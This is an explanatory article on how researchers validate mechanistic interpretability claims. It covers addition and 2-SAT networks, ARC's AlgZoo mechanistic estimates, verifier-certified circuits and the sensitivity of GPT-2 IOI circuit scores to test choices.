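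The shortcut would be justified if the network assigns the right state to all 100 digit pairs in each column, which takes 500 checks to confirm, and if its later steps use only these states to work out carries. A researcher could test the second condition with interchange interventions, for example by replacing the stored state for 4 + 5 with the one for 7 + 2 and checking that the carries stay the same.

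Quirke and colleagues have part of this evidence. When they plotted the outputs of certain attention heads, the questions fell into clusters that matched the column states, though some heads had only two clusters instead of three. Ablations and swaps confirmed that particular heads supply information about carries for particular digits of the answer. But the researchers only inferred that the neurons perform TriAdd, the step that passes a carry along the chain.

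The right classes depend on the algorithm the network uses. At one point, Quirke and colleagues thought the network might store the full sum of each column, from 0 to 18. Such a network could also add perfectly, but 243 questions would test very few of its 19⁵ (about 2.5 million) possible combinations of column sums. The researchers dropped the idea after experiments showed that the network still adds pairs of digits at a later stage, which would be unnecessary if it had already stored the sums.

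Networks can also use information that should be irrelevant. Quirke and colleagues trained some networks to both add and subtract, and these began to predict the sign of the answer from the first digit of the question, since a first number starting with 8 or 9 is probably the larger one. A network could therefore process two subtractions differently even when they need the same borrowing. One of these networks had no failures in a million questions for either operation, but the researchers didn't call it known-good because they didn't fully understand its algorithm.

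Even the definition of a class can be wrong. Quirke and colleagues rank addition questions by how many columns a carry has to pass through, and they give frequencies of 5%, 21%, 34%, 28%, 11% and 2% for zero to five columns. But these are the chances that the digits add up to 10 or more in exactly that many columns. In 55555 + 55555, for example, they do so in all five, and each column produces a carry without needing one from another column. If the researchers had sorted questions this way, their hardest class would contain no chains, because a carry only passes through a column whose digits add up to 9, and no column in that class does. Their example for the class is a full chain, so perhaps only the frequencies are wrong.

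### A logic puzzle with ten conditions

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) used random samples instead of classes, but tested each step of their explanation separately. Their main example is a network that solves a logic puzzle called 2-SAT.

Suppose a party host must invite Ann or Bob, and must also invite Bob or leave out Cara. Inviting only Bob meets both conditions. But no guest list can meet all four of these: "Ann or Bob", "Ann or not Bob", "Bob or not Ann", and "not Ann or not Bob". A 2-SAT puzzle is a list of such conditions, each joining two items with "or". The list is called a *formula*, and it is *satisfiable* if some set of choices meets every condition.

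The formulas in this study have ten conditions, called *clauses*, and up to five true-or-false variables. One formula therefore has at most 2⁵ = 32 possible *assignments* of values, and a computer can easily try them all. But each clause has two places, and each place has ten options, since it can hold any of the five variables or its opposite. With 20 places to fill, there are up to 10²⁰ formulas, as many as there are ten-digit addition problems.

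Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 1.2 million random formulas, half of them satisfiable. It gave the right answer for 99.76% of another 800,000.

According to their explanation, the first layer stores each clause at the position of its second variable, where attention goes mostly to the clause's two variables. The second layer then checks whether particular assignments satisfy the formula. Only 34 of its 512 neurons have a noticeable effect on the output, and all of them push it towards "satisfiable". Neuron 10, for example, is usually active if the formula is satisfied by TFFFF, TFTFF or TTFFF, where the letters give the values of the five variables in order. The network outputs "satisfiable" if at least one of the 34 neurons is active enough.

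The researchers wrote two sets of rules for these neurons. In the simpler set, each neuron has a list of assignments and is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other set uses small decision trees, which allow exceptions such as "satisfied by TTFFF but not by FTFTF".

### Four axioms

Palumbo and colleagues divide the network and the explanation into the same three steps: reading the clauses, activating the neurons and giving the answer. They then state four axioms that a valid explanation should meet at every step.

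The network works with activations and the explanation with symbols such as clauses, so the axioms need translations between them. For step i, αᵢ translates activations into symbols and γᵢ translates symbols into activations. On input x, the network's activations after step i are Tᵢ(x), the explanation's symbols after the same step are Hᵢ(x), and the network's final answer is T(x). The function hᵢ is the explanation's version of step i alone, and Rᵢ is the part of the network after step i. Each equation must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for a random input, where ε is the allowed error rate.

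| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | Run the network and the explanation from the start, and their states match after step i | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(x) |
| 2. Component equivalence | Start the explanation from the network's state before step i, and their states match after it | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))) |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | Replace everything up to step i with the explanation, and the final answer stays the same | T(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(x))) |
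| 4. Component replaceability | Replace only step i with the explanation, and the final answer stays the same | T(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))))) |

Interchange interventions compare only final outputs, while axioms 1 and 2 compare the internal states directly.

The prefix axioms are needed because errors can build up across steps. If each step is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on up to 1% times the number of steps, so with 100 steps it could be wrong on every input. To demonstrate this, the researchers replaced each clause in the explanation's first step with a random one 1% of the time, which affected nearly 10% of formulas. The component error rates for the later steps didn't change, but the explanation's final answer differed from the network's on 3.15% of formulas, up from 1.28%.

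### Error rates on 80,000 formulas

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on 80,000 random formulas that they had not used to build the explanation. The table gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for each error rate.

| Axiom | Reading the clauses | Activating the neurons (lists / trees) | Giving the answer (lists / trees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 30.9% / 18.2% | 0.29% / 1.28% |
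| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 30.9% / 18.2% | 0.43% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 0.29% / 1.28% | 0.29% / 1.28% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 0.29% / 1.28% | 0.43% |

The researchers could read the right clauses from the first layer's activations for every formula, ignoring the order of the two variables in a clause. The 0.004% is the 3/n bound for 80,000 tests without a failure. But when the researchers replaced those activations with a standard version of each clause, the network's answer changed for about 4% of formulas. So the second layer also responds to something other than the list of clauses.

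The error rates for the neurons look high partly because one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as a failure. If errors in different neurons were independent, an 18.2% error rate would correspond to about 0.6% per neuron.

The low error rates for the final answer don't show that the network uses this particular mechanism, because any correct 2-SAT program would score the same on that test. Each of the 32 assignments is on at least one neuron's list, so the list rules give the right answer for every possible formula. They disagree with the network only where the network is wrong, and 0.29% is the upper end of the estimate of the network's error rate. Evidence for the mechanism has to come from the internal steps, where the lists do worse than the trees.

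The results also depend on the translations. Palumbo and colleagues count a neuron as active if its activation is above 0.5, but they translate "active" back into the number 2. With 0.5 instead, replacing the first two steps changed the answer for 13.5% of formulas with the lists and 24.9% with the trees. In the real network, several moderately active neurons may have to add up before the answer becomes "satisfiable", so the rule that one active neuron is enough is a simplification.

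Applying the axioms to the modulo-113 network of Nanda and colleagues raised a similar problem. The clock explanation matched on every pair tested, but only when two internal states counted as equal if their difference had no effect on later steps. When the values in the middle step were compared after rounding to one decimal place, the explanation failed on essentially every pair.

One part of the 2-SAT study covers every formula. The researchers used the attention weights to calculate the smallest share of attention that the second variable of a clause can give to its own clause. That share is more than half for every clause except the first, where any remaining attention goes to an opening bracket that carries no information. This calculation resembles the worst-case reasoning in compact proofs, but it covers only the first layer's attention, not what the neurons do with the result.

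### Rare inputs and typical inputs

Dividing the formulas into classes would have exposed two gaps in the decision-tree rules. None of the 34 rules makes a neuron active for a formula whose only solution is TFTFF or TTTFT, so the explanation wrongly calls such formulas unsatisfiable. In the random sample, these errors are just part of the 1.28%. Testing one formula for each of the 32 possible single solutions would have found both gaps. Six clauses are enough to write such a formula, because two can fix one variable and one more can fix each of the other four. An automated solver can also find such gaps. Palumbo and colleagues used one to check their rules against all formulas, but this tests the rules and not the network.

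But testing one formula per solution would reveal little about how the network handles the rest of the class. For every neuron that is usually active when a certain assignment satisfies the formula, Palumbo and colleagues could find a formula that the assignment satisfies but that doesn't activate the neuron enough. A neuron's activity depends on which clauses the formula contains and how often each appears, and many different sets of clauses have the same solutions. In the addition networks, there is at least some evidence that members of a class are interchangeable, since the attention heads group digit pairs by column state.

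Stepwise checks on random samples would work badly for addition. A sample of 80,000 five-digit questions includes only three or four in which a carry runs through every column. If an explanation were wrong about all such questions, its error rate would rise by less than 0.005 percentage points.

One could combine the two methods by running the stepwise checks on a fixed number of questions from each carry class. Quirke and colleagues did part of this by recording which parts of the network each class needs. If a thousand random questions from the class of full five-digit chains produced no mismatch, the 3/n bound would put the number of failures at no more than about 1,350 of the 450,000 questions in that class. A random sample of all five-digit questions would need about 22 million questions to include a thousand full chains.

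## Networks with real-valued inputs

Ten-digit addition has a finite number of inputs, though too many to run. A network that takes real numbers has infinitely many possible inputs, even if it takes only one number between 0 and 1. Researchers can sometimes still check them all in a *ReLU* network, whose neurons replace negative values with zero, because the function it computes consists of finitely many linear pieces.

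### Four triangles in a square

One of the two hand-built XOR networks from the first section computes a + b − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1), and the other computes max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a). Their outputs match on the four binary inputs. If a and b can be any real numbers from 0 to 1, the possible inputs form a square, with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis.

The first network's formula changes along the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right, where a + b = 1. Below that line it outputs a + b, and above it 2 − a − b. The second network's formula changes along the other diagonal, where a = b. The two diagonals cut the square into four triangles, and inside each triangle each network has a single formula. In the bottom triangle, for example, the outputs are a + b and a − b, which differ by 2b.

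One subtraction in each of the four triangles is enough to compare the two networks on all of the square's infinitely many inputs. In every triangle, the difference is twice the distance to the square's nearest edge. The networks therefore agree only on the square's edges and differ most at its centre.

In a ReLU network, each neuron is either on or off for a given input. As long as no neuron switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a *linear region*. A network with k neurons has at most 2ᵏ patterns, so the number of regions is finite, though it may be huge.

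### Ten weights and six wedges

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a collection of small trained networks in January 2026, with between 8 and 1,408 weights each. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents them as test cases for understanding a network completely. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence drawn from a standard normal distribution.

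These networks are *recurrent*, meaning they read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. Each neuron adds a multiple of the new number to a weighted sum of all the neurons' previous values, and replaces a negative result with zero. After the last number, the network computes one logit for each position.

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes in detail has two neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers, x and then y. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the network only has to compare them. ARC also built a perfect version by hand. One of its neurons ends up holding max(0, y − x) and the other max(0, x − y). The second position's logit exceeds the first's by 2(x − y), which is positive exactly when y is smaller.

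The trained network has the same layout but less tidy weights. It has no bias terms, so doubling both inputs doubles both logits and leaves the answer unchanged. Its regions are therefore wedges that meet at the origin. Six of the eight conceivable on/off patterns occur. In each wedge, the second position's logit minus the first's is αx − βy, where α and β are positive numbers that differ from wedge to wedge.

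In two of the wedges α is smaller than β, and in two others it is larger. Each of these four wedges lies entirely on one side of the line x = y, where the inequality between α and β guarantees the right answer. For example, if x and y are positive, y is larger than x, and β is larger than α, then βy is larger than αx, so the lead is negative and the network correctly picks the first position.

The other two wedges contain the line x = y, where the answer should change. The network changes its answer where αx = βy instead, so it is right throughout these wedges only if α and β are equal. Training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048. At 45 degrees, two lines whose slopes differ by 1/2,048 are 1/4,096 of a radian apart, which leaves a thin sliver of wrong answers in each wedge. The two slivers together take up 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π radians in a circle. The normal distribution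 favours no direction, so the error rate is

1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000.

ARC's measurements of the network's error rate were very close to this. Estimating such a small rate from random inputs would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

### Forty bits of surprise

ARC calls a result like this a *mechanistic estimate*, an estimate of a network's accuracy deduced from its weights rather than from sampled runs. ARC treats an explanation of a trained network as such an estimate. Someone could make a crude estimate without looking at the network, such as 10% accuracy for a network that chooses among ten positions. ARC therefore needs a way to grade estimates, and one of its two methods is *surprise accounting*.

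Surprise is measured in bits. A check that had an even chance of coming out the other way adds one bit, and a coincidence with odds of 1 in 2,048 adds 11, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. The total includes the surprising facts that the explanation relies on and any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy once the explanation is known.

| What ARC checked in the ten-weight network | Bits |
|---|---|
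| The sign of each weight | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between neurons is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of α and β is larger in four wedges | 4 |
| That α and β nearly match in the other two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The estimate is almost exact, so the accuracy itself adds close to nothing. (Four of the bits look redundant. The sizes of the weights between neurons already determine which of α and β is larger in those four wedges, so 36 might be a fairer total.)

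ARC claims full understanding when the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. The idea is that training must produce any apparent coincidences in the network, so a good explanation shouldn't leave more of them than training could have produced. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, since training probably had to make the coefficients in the last two wedges nearly equal. But nobody has measured the optimisation directly. The only firm upper limit ARC gives is the size of the weights, which would be 320 bits if each weight takes up 32 bits.

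### Using symmetry to check fewer regions

The next network, with four neurons and 32 weights, finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Its neurons allow up to 512 on/off patterns. Many of these may never occur, but ARC no longer considers a region-by-region check a good explanation. ARC's researchers instead used approximate symmetries in the weights so that one check could replace several.

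The hand-built two-number network has an exact symmetry of this kind. Reversing the signs of x and y swaps the values of its two neurons, which reverses the lead. The correct answer also reverses, because the smaller of two numbers becomes the larger when both change sign. The network has four wedges, and if it is right in one, it is also right in the opposite one, so two checks are enough, one for each opposite pair. A similar symmetry is possible with three numbers, because the second-largest is the middle one and stays in the middle when all the signs change.

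In a trained network, a symmetry like this holds only roughly. Relying on it takes less work and fewer surprising facts, but makes the estimate less precise. ARC produced two estimates for the 32-weight network, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation. Both are roughly as efficient as random sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the ten-weight one.

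| Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Weights | Accuracy | Conceivable on/off patterns | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 512 | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | about 4 × 10⁴³ | 99% (with 22 neurons) |

The last row shows why region counting fails. The first number's sign allows two patterns, and for each of these, 16 neurons over the nine remaining steps allow 2¹⁴⁴ combinations. Most of these patterns probably never occur, but ARC expects the number of real regions to grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. Checking them would take far longer than sampling. Even a completed list wouldn't count as understanding, because it would contain far more bits of surprise than the 432 weights do.

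### The challenge of matching random sampling

ARC also grades an estimate by comparing its error with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. For an accuracy of 95.3%, the average squared error of an estimate from N random runs is 0.953 × 0.047 / N. With 1,000 runs, the typical error is about 0.7 percentage points. One run of the 432-weight network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a mechanistic estimate that uses 2.9 million multiplications has to get within about 0.7 percentage points to match sampling.

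In its post, ARC challenges others to find a method that does this for the 432-weight network. A method could give the right answer for one network by luck, or because the answer was written into it, so ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably and averaging the method's squared error over many noisy copies. ARC would regard a method that matched sampling on this network as a major breakthrough, and considers full understanding even harder.

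The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the rule with a function that returns 0 or 1. Suppose the function takes 20 bits, a rough analysis of its structure predicts an average of 0, and the first hundred inputs tried all return 1. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100 out of 1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because the results so far provide no structural reason to change the prediction of 0 for the other inputs.

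If the function does always return 1, that estimate is badly wrong. ARC expects that a short explanation of the pattern would then exist, and proposes giving it to the estimator as advice. Its *matching sampling principle* conjectures that, with suitable advice, a mechanistic estimator can do at least as well as random sampling for any network and any budget.

Researchers hope that mechanistic estimates will do much better than sampling on rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs to see a single catastrophe, but someone who knows about the three failures can estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. A mechanistic estimate only has to be close on average, unlike the compact proofs for the largest-of-four networks, which give guarantees and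 whose worst-case errors compound.

### What is known about the 432-weight network

ARC found a simple role for five of the 16 neurons. Neurons 2 and 4 depend almost entirely on each other and the latest number. Neuron 2 approximately holds the largest number before the latest one, or zero if all the earlier numbers were negative. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that value. If the sequence starts 3, 5, 4, 7, their values are as follows:

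| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 |

At each step, neuron 2 takes on the sum of the two previous values, which is the old record. Neuron 4 subtracts that sum from the new number and replaces a negative result with zero.

Neurons 7, 6 and 1 build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest one. Neuron 6 holds the same difference but leaves the second-to-last number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-to-last. These "leave-one-out" maximums are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. The maximum then drops to the second-largest number, which the network must locate.

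ARC's hand-built version computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and reaches 99% accuracy. (The maximums never fall below zero, so they lose track of the second-largest number when it is negative. That happens in 11 of every 1,024 sequences on average, which may explain much of the remaining 1%.)

But the trained network can't be an exact copy of the hand-built one, because it has 16 neurons rather than 22. Most of its other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to parts of the hand-built network. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximations, and their errors grow as the neurons get more complicated. ARC hasn't used these findings to produce a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy, so by its own standard it hasn't adequately explained the network.

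A reader commenting on ARC's *AlgZoo* fitted the activity of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, using coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The fit had an R² of 0.992 overall and about 0.95 for some subsets. The reader could only partly explain how the network's weights produce this pattern, and hadn't studied most of the other neurons.

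Another reader, Martin Keane, set every number in the sequence to zero except the largest two, and accuracy rose to 100%. The network's errors must therefore come from interference by the other eight numbers. Keane also found that disabling almost any neuron hurt accuracy badly, and that the network encodes its answer differently depending on which of the two largest numbers comes first.

Keane went back to on/off patterns when asked whether this could become a mechanistic estimate, with the correlations deduced from the weights rather than observed. With only two non-zero numbers, the pattern soon settles and depends mostly on their positions. There are 90 pairs of positions, and for each pair Keane could collapse the later steps into a single linear calculation. This makes the network much easier to study but removes the source of the errors, so an estimate based on these simplified sequences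 would be 100%, while the real accuracy is 95.3%.

### Random networks as a first step

Nobody appears to have met the challenge since then. ARC has instead worked on networks with random weights, which it compares to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so a method that works at the start of training might be updated as training proceeds.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a particular random network over normally distributed inputs without running it, by following the whole distribution of inputs through the layers. For example, a neuron might compute max(0, x + y), where x and y are independent standard normal variables. The sum x + y is normally distributed with variance 2, so a textbook formula gives the neuron's average output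 as √2 / √(2π), or about 0.564.

The difficulty starts in the next layer, because the neuron's output no longer has a normal distribution. In a wide layer, each neuron adds up many such outputs, and the sum is again close to normal. The researchers describe the remaining deviation with *cumulants*, a series of statistics starting with the averages, variances and covariances, followed by higher-order terms that are all zero for a normal distribution. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough.

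They proved that for networks with polynomial neurons, a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The experiments used ReLU neurons, which the proof doesn't cover. With 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the algorithm was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers it was 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The unoptimised code often took longer to run than sampling did.

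The method did especially well on rare events. A sample of 5,695 runs gives almost no information about an event with a probability far below 1 in 5,695. Using a similar amount of computation, Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than that, with a relative error under 30%.

This method can't handle AlgZoo's 432-weight network. The network has only 16 neurons, so sums over them may not be close to normal. It is also recurrent, and ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder because they reuse their weights. Most importantly, the network is trained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular higher-order terms important, so the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. In a 2026 overview, one of ARC's researchers says the group doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of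 turning learned structure into advice.

ARC also started a public contest to improve on its results for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. ARC allows any method but strongly expects the best ones to avoid sampling. But one early entry, described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), beat the sampling reference by using a fixed set of carefully spaced inputs that doesn't depend on the network. Its score, which is based on squared error, was 4.2 times better on 50 random networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the second phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and closed on 17 October 2026. Even a winning method would leave the AlgZoo challenge open, because the contest doesn't include trained networks.

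### Certifying a circuit over a range of inputs

Mechanistic estimates concern averages over all inputs. Hadad and colleagues seek a stricter guarantee, a proof that a circuit stays close to the full network for every input in a small continuous region. They use a *verifier*, a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a forbidden kind of output, and tries to prove that no input in the range produces that kind of output.

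A verifier can avoid listing every linear region by calculating bounds that cover many regions at once. For example, the XOR network computes max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a). If a and b each range from 0.4 to 0.6, both differences lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so each neuron outputs at most 0.2 and the total is at most 0.4. The true maximum is 0.2, because the two neurons are never on together. The bound of 0.4 is too loose to prove that the output stays below 0.3. Splitting the range along the line a = b turns one neuron off in each half, which lowers the bound to 0.2 and completes the proof.

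Verifiers normally examine one network, but this claim involves both the circuit and the full network, so Hadad and colleagues join them into one larger network. To certify *input robustness*, they feed the same input to the full network and to a copy in which everything outside the circuit has a fixed value, such as zero. The verifier searches the region for an input on which the two sets of logits differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

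The two hand-built XOR networks give the same outputs at the four corners, but if each coordinate can move by 0.1, their outputs can differ by up to 0.2 near every corner. A verifier with a tolerance of 0.1 would therefore reject the claim that one network can replace the other.

The second guarantee, *patching robustness*, covers the replacement values used in ablation. The circuit runs on one fixed input, while the full network runs on any other input from the region and supplies the activations for everything outside the circuit. The verifier must show that the circuit's logits stay within the tolerance whichever input supplies those activations. The guarantee therefore covers a continuous range of values that the network can produce, instead of only zero, an average or a few recorded values. A single query can certify both kinds of robustness.

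### How often sampled circuits failed

To find a circuit, the researchers started with the full network and tried removing one component at a time, keeping a removal only if the smaller circuit still passed the test. They ran this search once with the verifier as the test and once with an ordinary check on sampled inputs, then judged the circuits from both searches by the verifier's standard.

The networks classify or interpret images from four standard datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and TaxiNet, a real-world dataset that other verification researchers have used. The components are single neurons in the MNIST network and image filters in the others. Each search produced 100 circuits, one per batch of images. The table gives the averages for input robustness.

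| Images | Size of sampled circuits | Sampled circuits that were robust | Size of verified circuits | Time to find a verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Between 53% and 91% of the sampled circuits failed. All the verified circuits passed, which was guaranteed because the search only accepted removals that the verifier had approved. More informatively, they needed at most about three extra components on average. The verified search was slower than the sampling-based search, which took less than a second.

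Patching gave a similar result. Between 38% and 58% of the circuits found by setting other components to zero (zero ablation) were robust, depending on the images. With average values instead of zeros, the range was 33% to 63%. The verified circuits were about the same size, and smaller for MNIST, with 17 neurons compared with 20 for zero ablation.

A circuit fails these tests if the logits differ by more than the tolerance at even one point in the region, so a circuit that fails may still be right at most points. The predicted class may not change even where the logits differ. The guarantees for verified circuits cover only small neighbourhoods around particular images, and a new photograph would normally fall outside all of them.

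### How small is minimal?

The third guarantee concerns circuit size. Adolfi and colleagues defined a quasi-minimal circuit, in which at least one component is essential. Hadad and colleagues add stricter definitions and illustrate them with a toy network that combines six components by XOR. The first component outputs x₂, the second and third output x₁, the fourth and fifth output x₁ XOR x₂, and the sixth always outputs 0. The second and third components cancel, as do the fourth and fifth, so the full network outputs x₂.

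| Kind of minimality | What it requires | Example in the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks the circuit | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | 1 |

The third row is stricter than the second because two components' effects can cancel. Removing only component 2 or only component 3 from the circuit 1, 2, 3 breaks it, but removing both leaves a working circuit.

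A search that removes one component at a time can miss pairs that can be removed together but not separately. Hadad and colleagues proved that this can't happen if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Ordinary tests don't guarantee that property, but certifying input robustness and patching robustness together does, under two conditions. The patching range must include the input range, and the network must be able to produce any mixture of activations from different inputs. The second condition is hard to meet because a network's neurons usually depend on one another.

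To find the smallest circuit, the researchers search for small groups of components from which every working circuit must include at least one. The smallest set containing at least one member of each group gives a lower limit on the circuit's size, and if the verifier certifies that set as a circuit, no smaller one exists. In some of their runs, the one-at-a-time search had already reached this limit.

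A network can have more than one certified, subset-minimal circuit. The toy network has five, which are component 1 alone and the four pairs that combine component 2 or 3 with component 4 or 5. All five match the full network on every input, but component 1 copies x₂ directly, while each pair computes x₂ by cancelling x₁.

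## Language-model circuits tested on sampled prompts

Certified circuits cover small changes to an image's pixel values. Swapping one word for another is a much bigger change, so researchers mostly test language-model circuits on samples of prompts. They write a sentence with gaps, called a *template*, fill the gaps from lists of words, run the model on some of the resulting prompts, and report an average.

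Their standard example is the sentence-completion task from Mahale's study, in which GPT-2 small has to name Mary as the person John gives a drink to. The task is called *indirect object identification* (IOI), and Wang and colleagues published a circuit for it. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified version in which one attention head detects the name that occurs twice, a second marks that name for suppression, and a third raises the logits of all the other names.

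To test the circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it by substituting activity from corrupted prompts, such as "When Peter and Jackie went to the store, Frank gave a drink to". They then measure how far the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John". Wang's team reported that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

### Could anyone run every prompt?

An IOI template has blanks for two names, a place and an object. Chen and colleagues list eight objects: ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack. If the other lists hold 100 names and eight places, one version of a template gives 100 × 99 × 8 × 8 = 633,600 prompts. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reuses the 15 templates that Wang's team wrote. Each template has two versions, which introduce the names in opposite orders, so the total is about 19 million prompts.

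GPT-2 small has 124 million weights and needs roughly two operations per weight for each word. A 20-word prompt takes about 5 billion operations, and all 19 million prompts take about 670 times as many operations as brute force on the largest-of-four task. At the speed Gross gave for those networks, they would take 11 to 17 hours. So someone could run the model on the whole domain, if the domain contains only the prompts these lists generate.

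Testing the circuit can take far more computation, because each run may need a second prompt to supply the replacement activity. Even if the list of corrupted prompts is only as long as the first list, there are about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ pairs. Running them all would take about six times the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Replacing the activity with a fixed average removes the need for pairs, but the result then depends on that average.

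### What the 87% depends on

In 2024, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed how much the 87% depends on details of the test. Wang's team described their circuit as a set of connections between attention heads, but tested it by replacing the activity of whole heads. This left every connection between two circuit heads in place, including those outside the circuit. When Miller's team replaced the activity on all connections outside the circuit, the circuit's lead rose to nearly 150% of the full model's, so the circuit exaggerated the model's preference by nearly half rather than matching it closely.

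Miller's team could reproduce the 87% only by averaging the replacement activity over about four prompts, and averaging over more prompts raised the score. They suspect that an average over so few prompts still pushes the model towards particular wrong names.

The score also depends on whether the researcher averages before or after dividing. Wang's team divided the circuit's average lead by the model's average lead. Miller's team thought it more natural to divide the circuit's lead by the model's lead on each prompt and then average the ratios. These three invented prompts show how much the results can differ.

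| Prompt | Lead in the full model | Lead in the circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 4.5 | 75% |
| B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 90% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 700% |
| Average | 3.33 | 2.90 | 288% |

Dividing the averages gives 2.90 / 3.33 = 87%, but the average of the shares is 288%. In the real data, some prompts scored over 10,000%.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue that such extreme scores are mostly harmless. Prompt C has the worst score in the table because the full model hardly prefers either name, so the researcher divides by almost zero. Its circuit's lead differs from the model's by only 0.6, compared with 1.5 for prompt A's circuit. Wu and colleagues also found that, on three tasks in GPT-2 small and the similarly sized Pythia-160M, the prompts with the worst scores tended to be those where the model had little preference.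 On those prompts, the gap between circuit and model before the division tended to be smaller.

In one of their examples, which tests whether the model prefers singular or plural verbs, a circuit with 31 connections missed the ideal score of 100% by 27 percentage points on one prompt. Adding more connections, which ought to help, made it miss by about 8,000 points. So the spread of single-prompt scores is weaker evidence against circuits than it looked in 2024. But the reply doesn't cover the choice between replacing heads and replacing connections, which also changed the average.

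### Searching for the worst prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which a circuit's output differs most from its model's. They tested the IOI circuit and two others. The *greater-than* circuit, also in GPT-2 small, continues sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The *docstring* circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts which parameter of a Python function the documentation will describe next. For each task, the researchers drew 1,000 prompts and 1,000 corrupted prompts and ran all one million combinations.

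They compared the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to every possible next word, using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the model gives a word probability p and the circuit gives it q, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all words. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model gives Mary 80% and John 20%, and the circuit gives Mary 20% and John 80%, the divergence is 0.83.

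| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

These divergences are large. If the model were certain of one word, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of about 1 in 170, and 14.64 would mean about 1 in 2.3 million. They are consistent with the 87%, which comes from comparing only two names, because a circuit can give Mary a much higher probability than John and still put most of its probability on other words.

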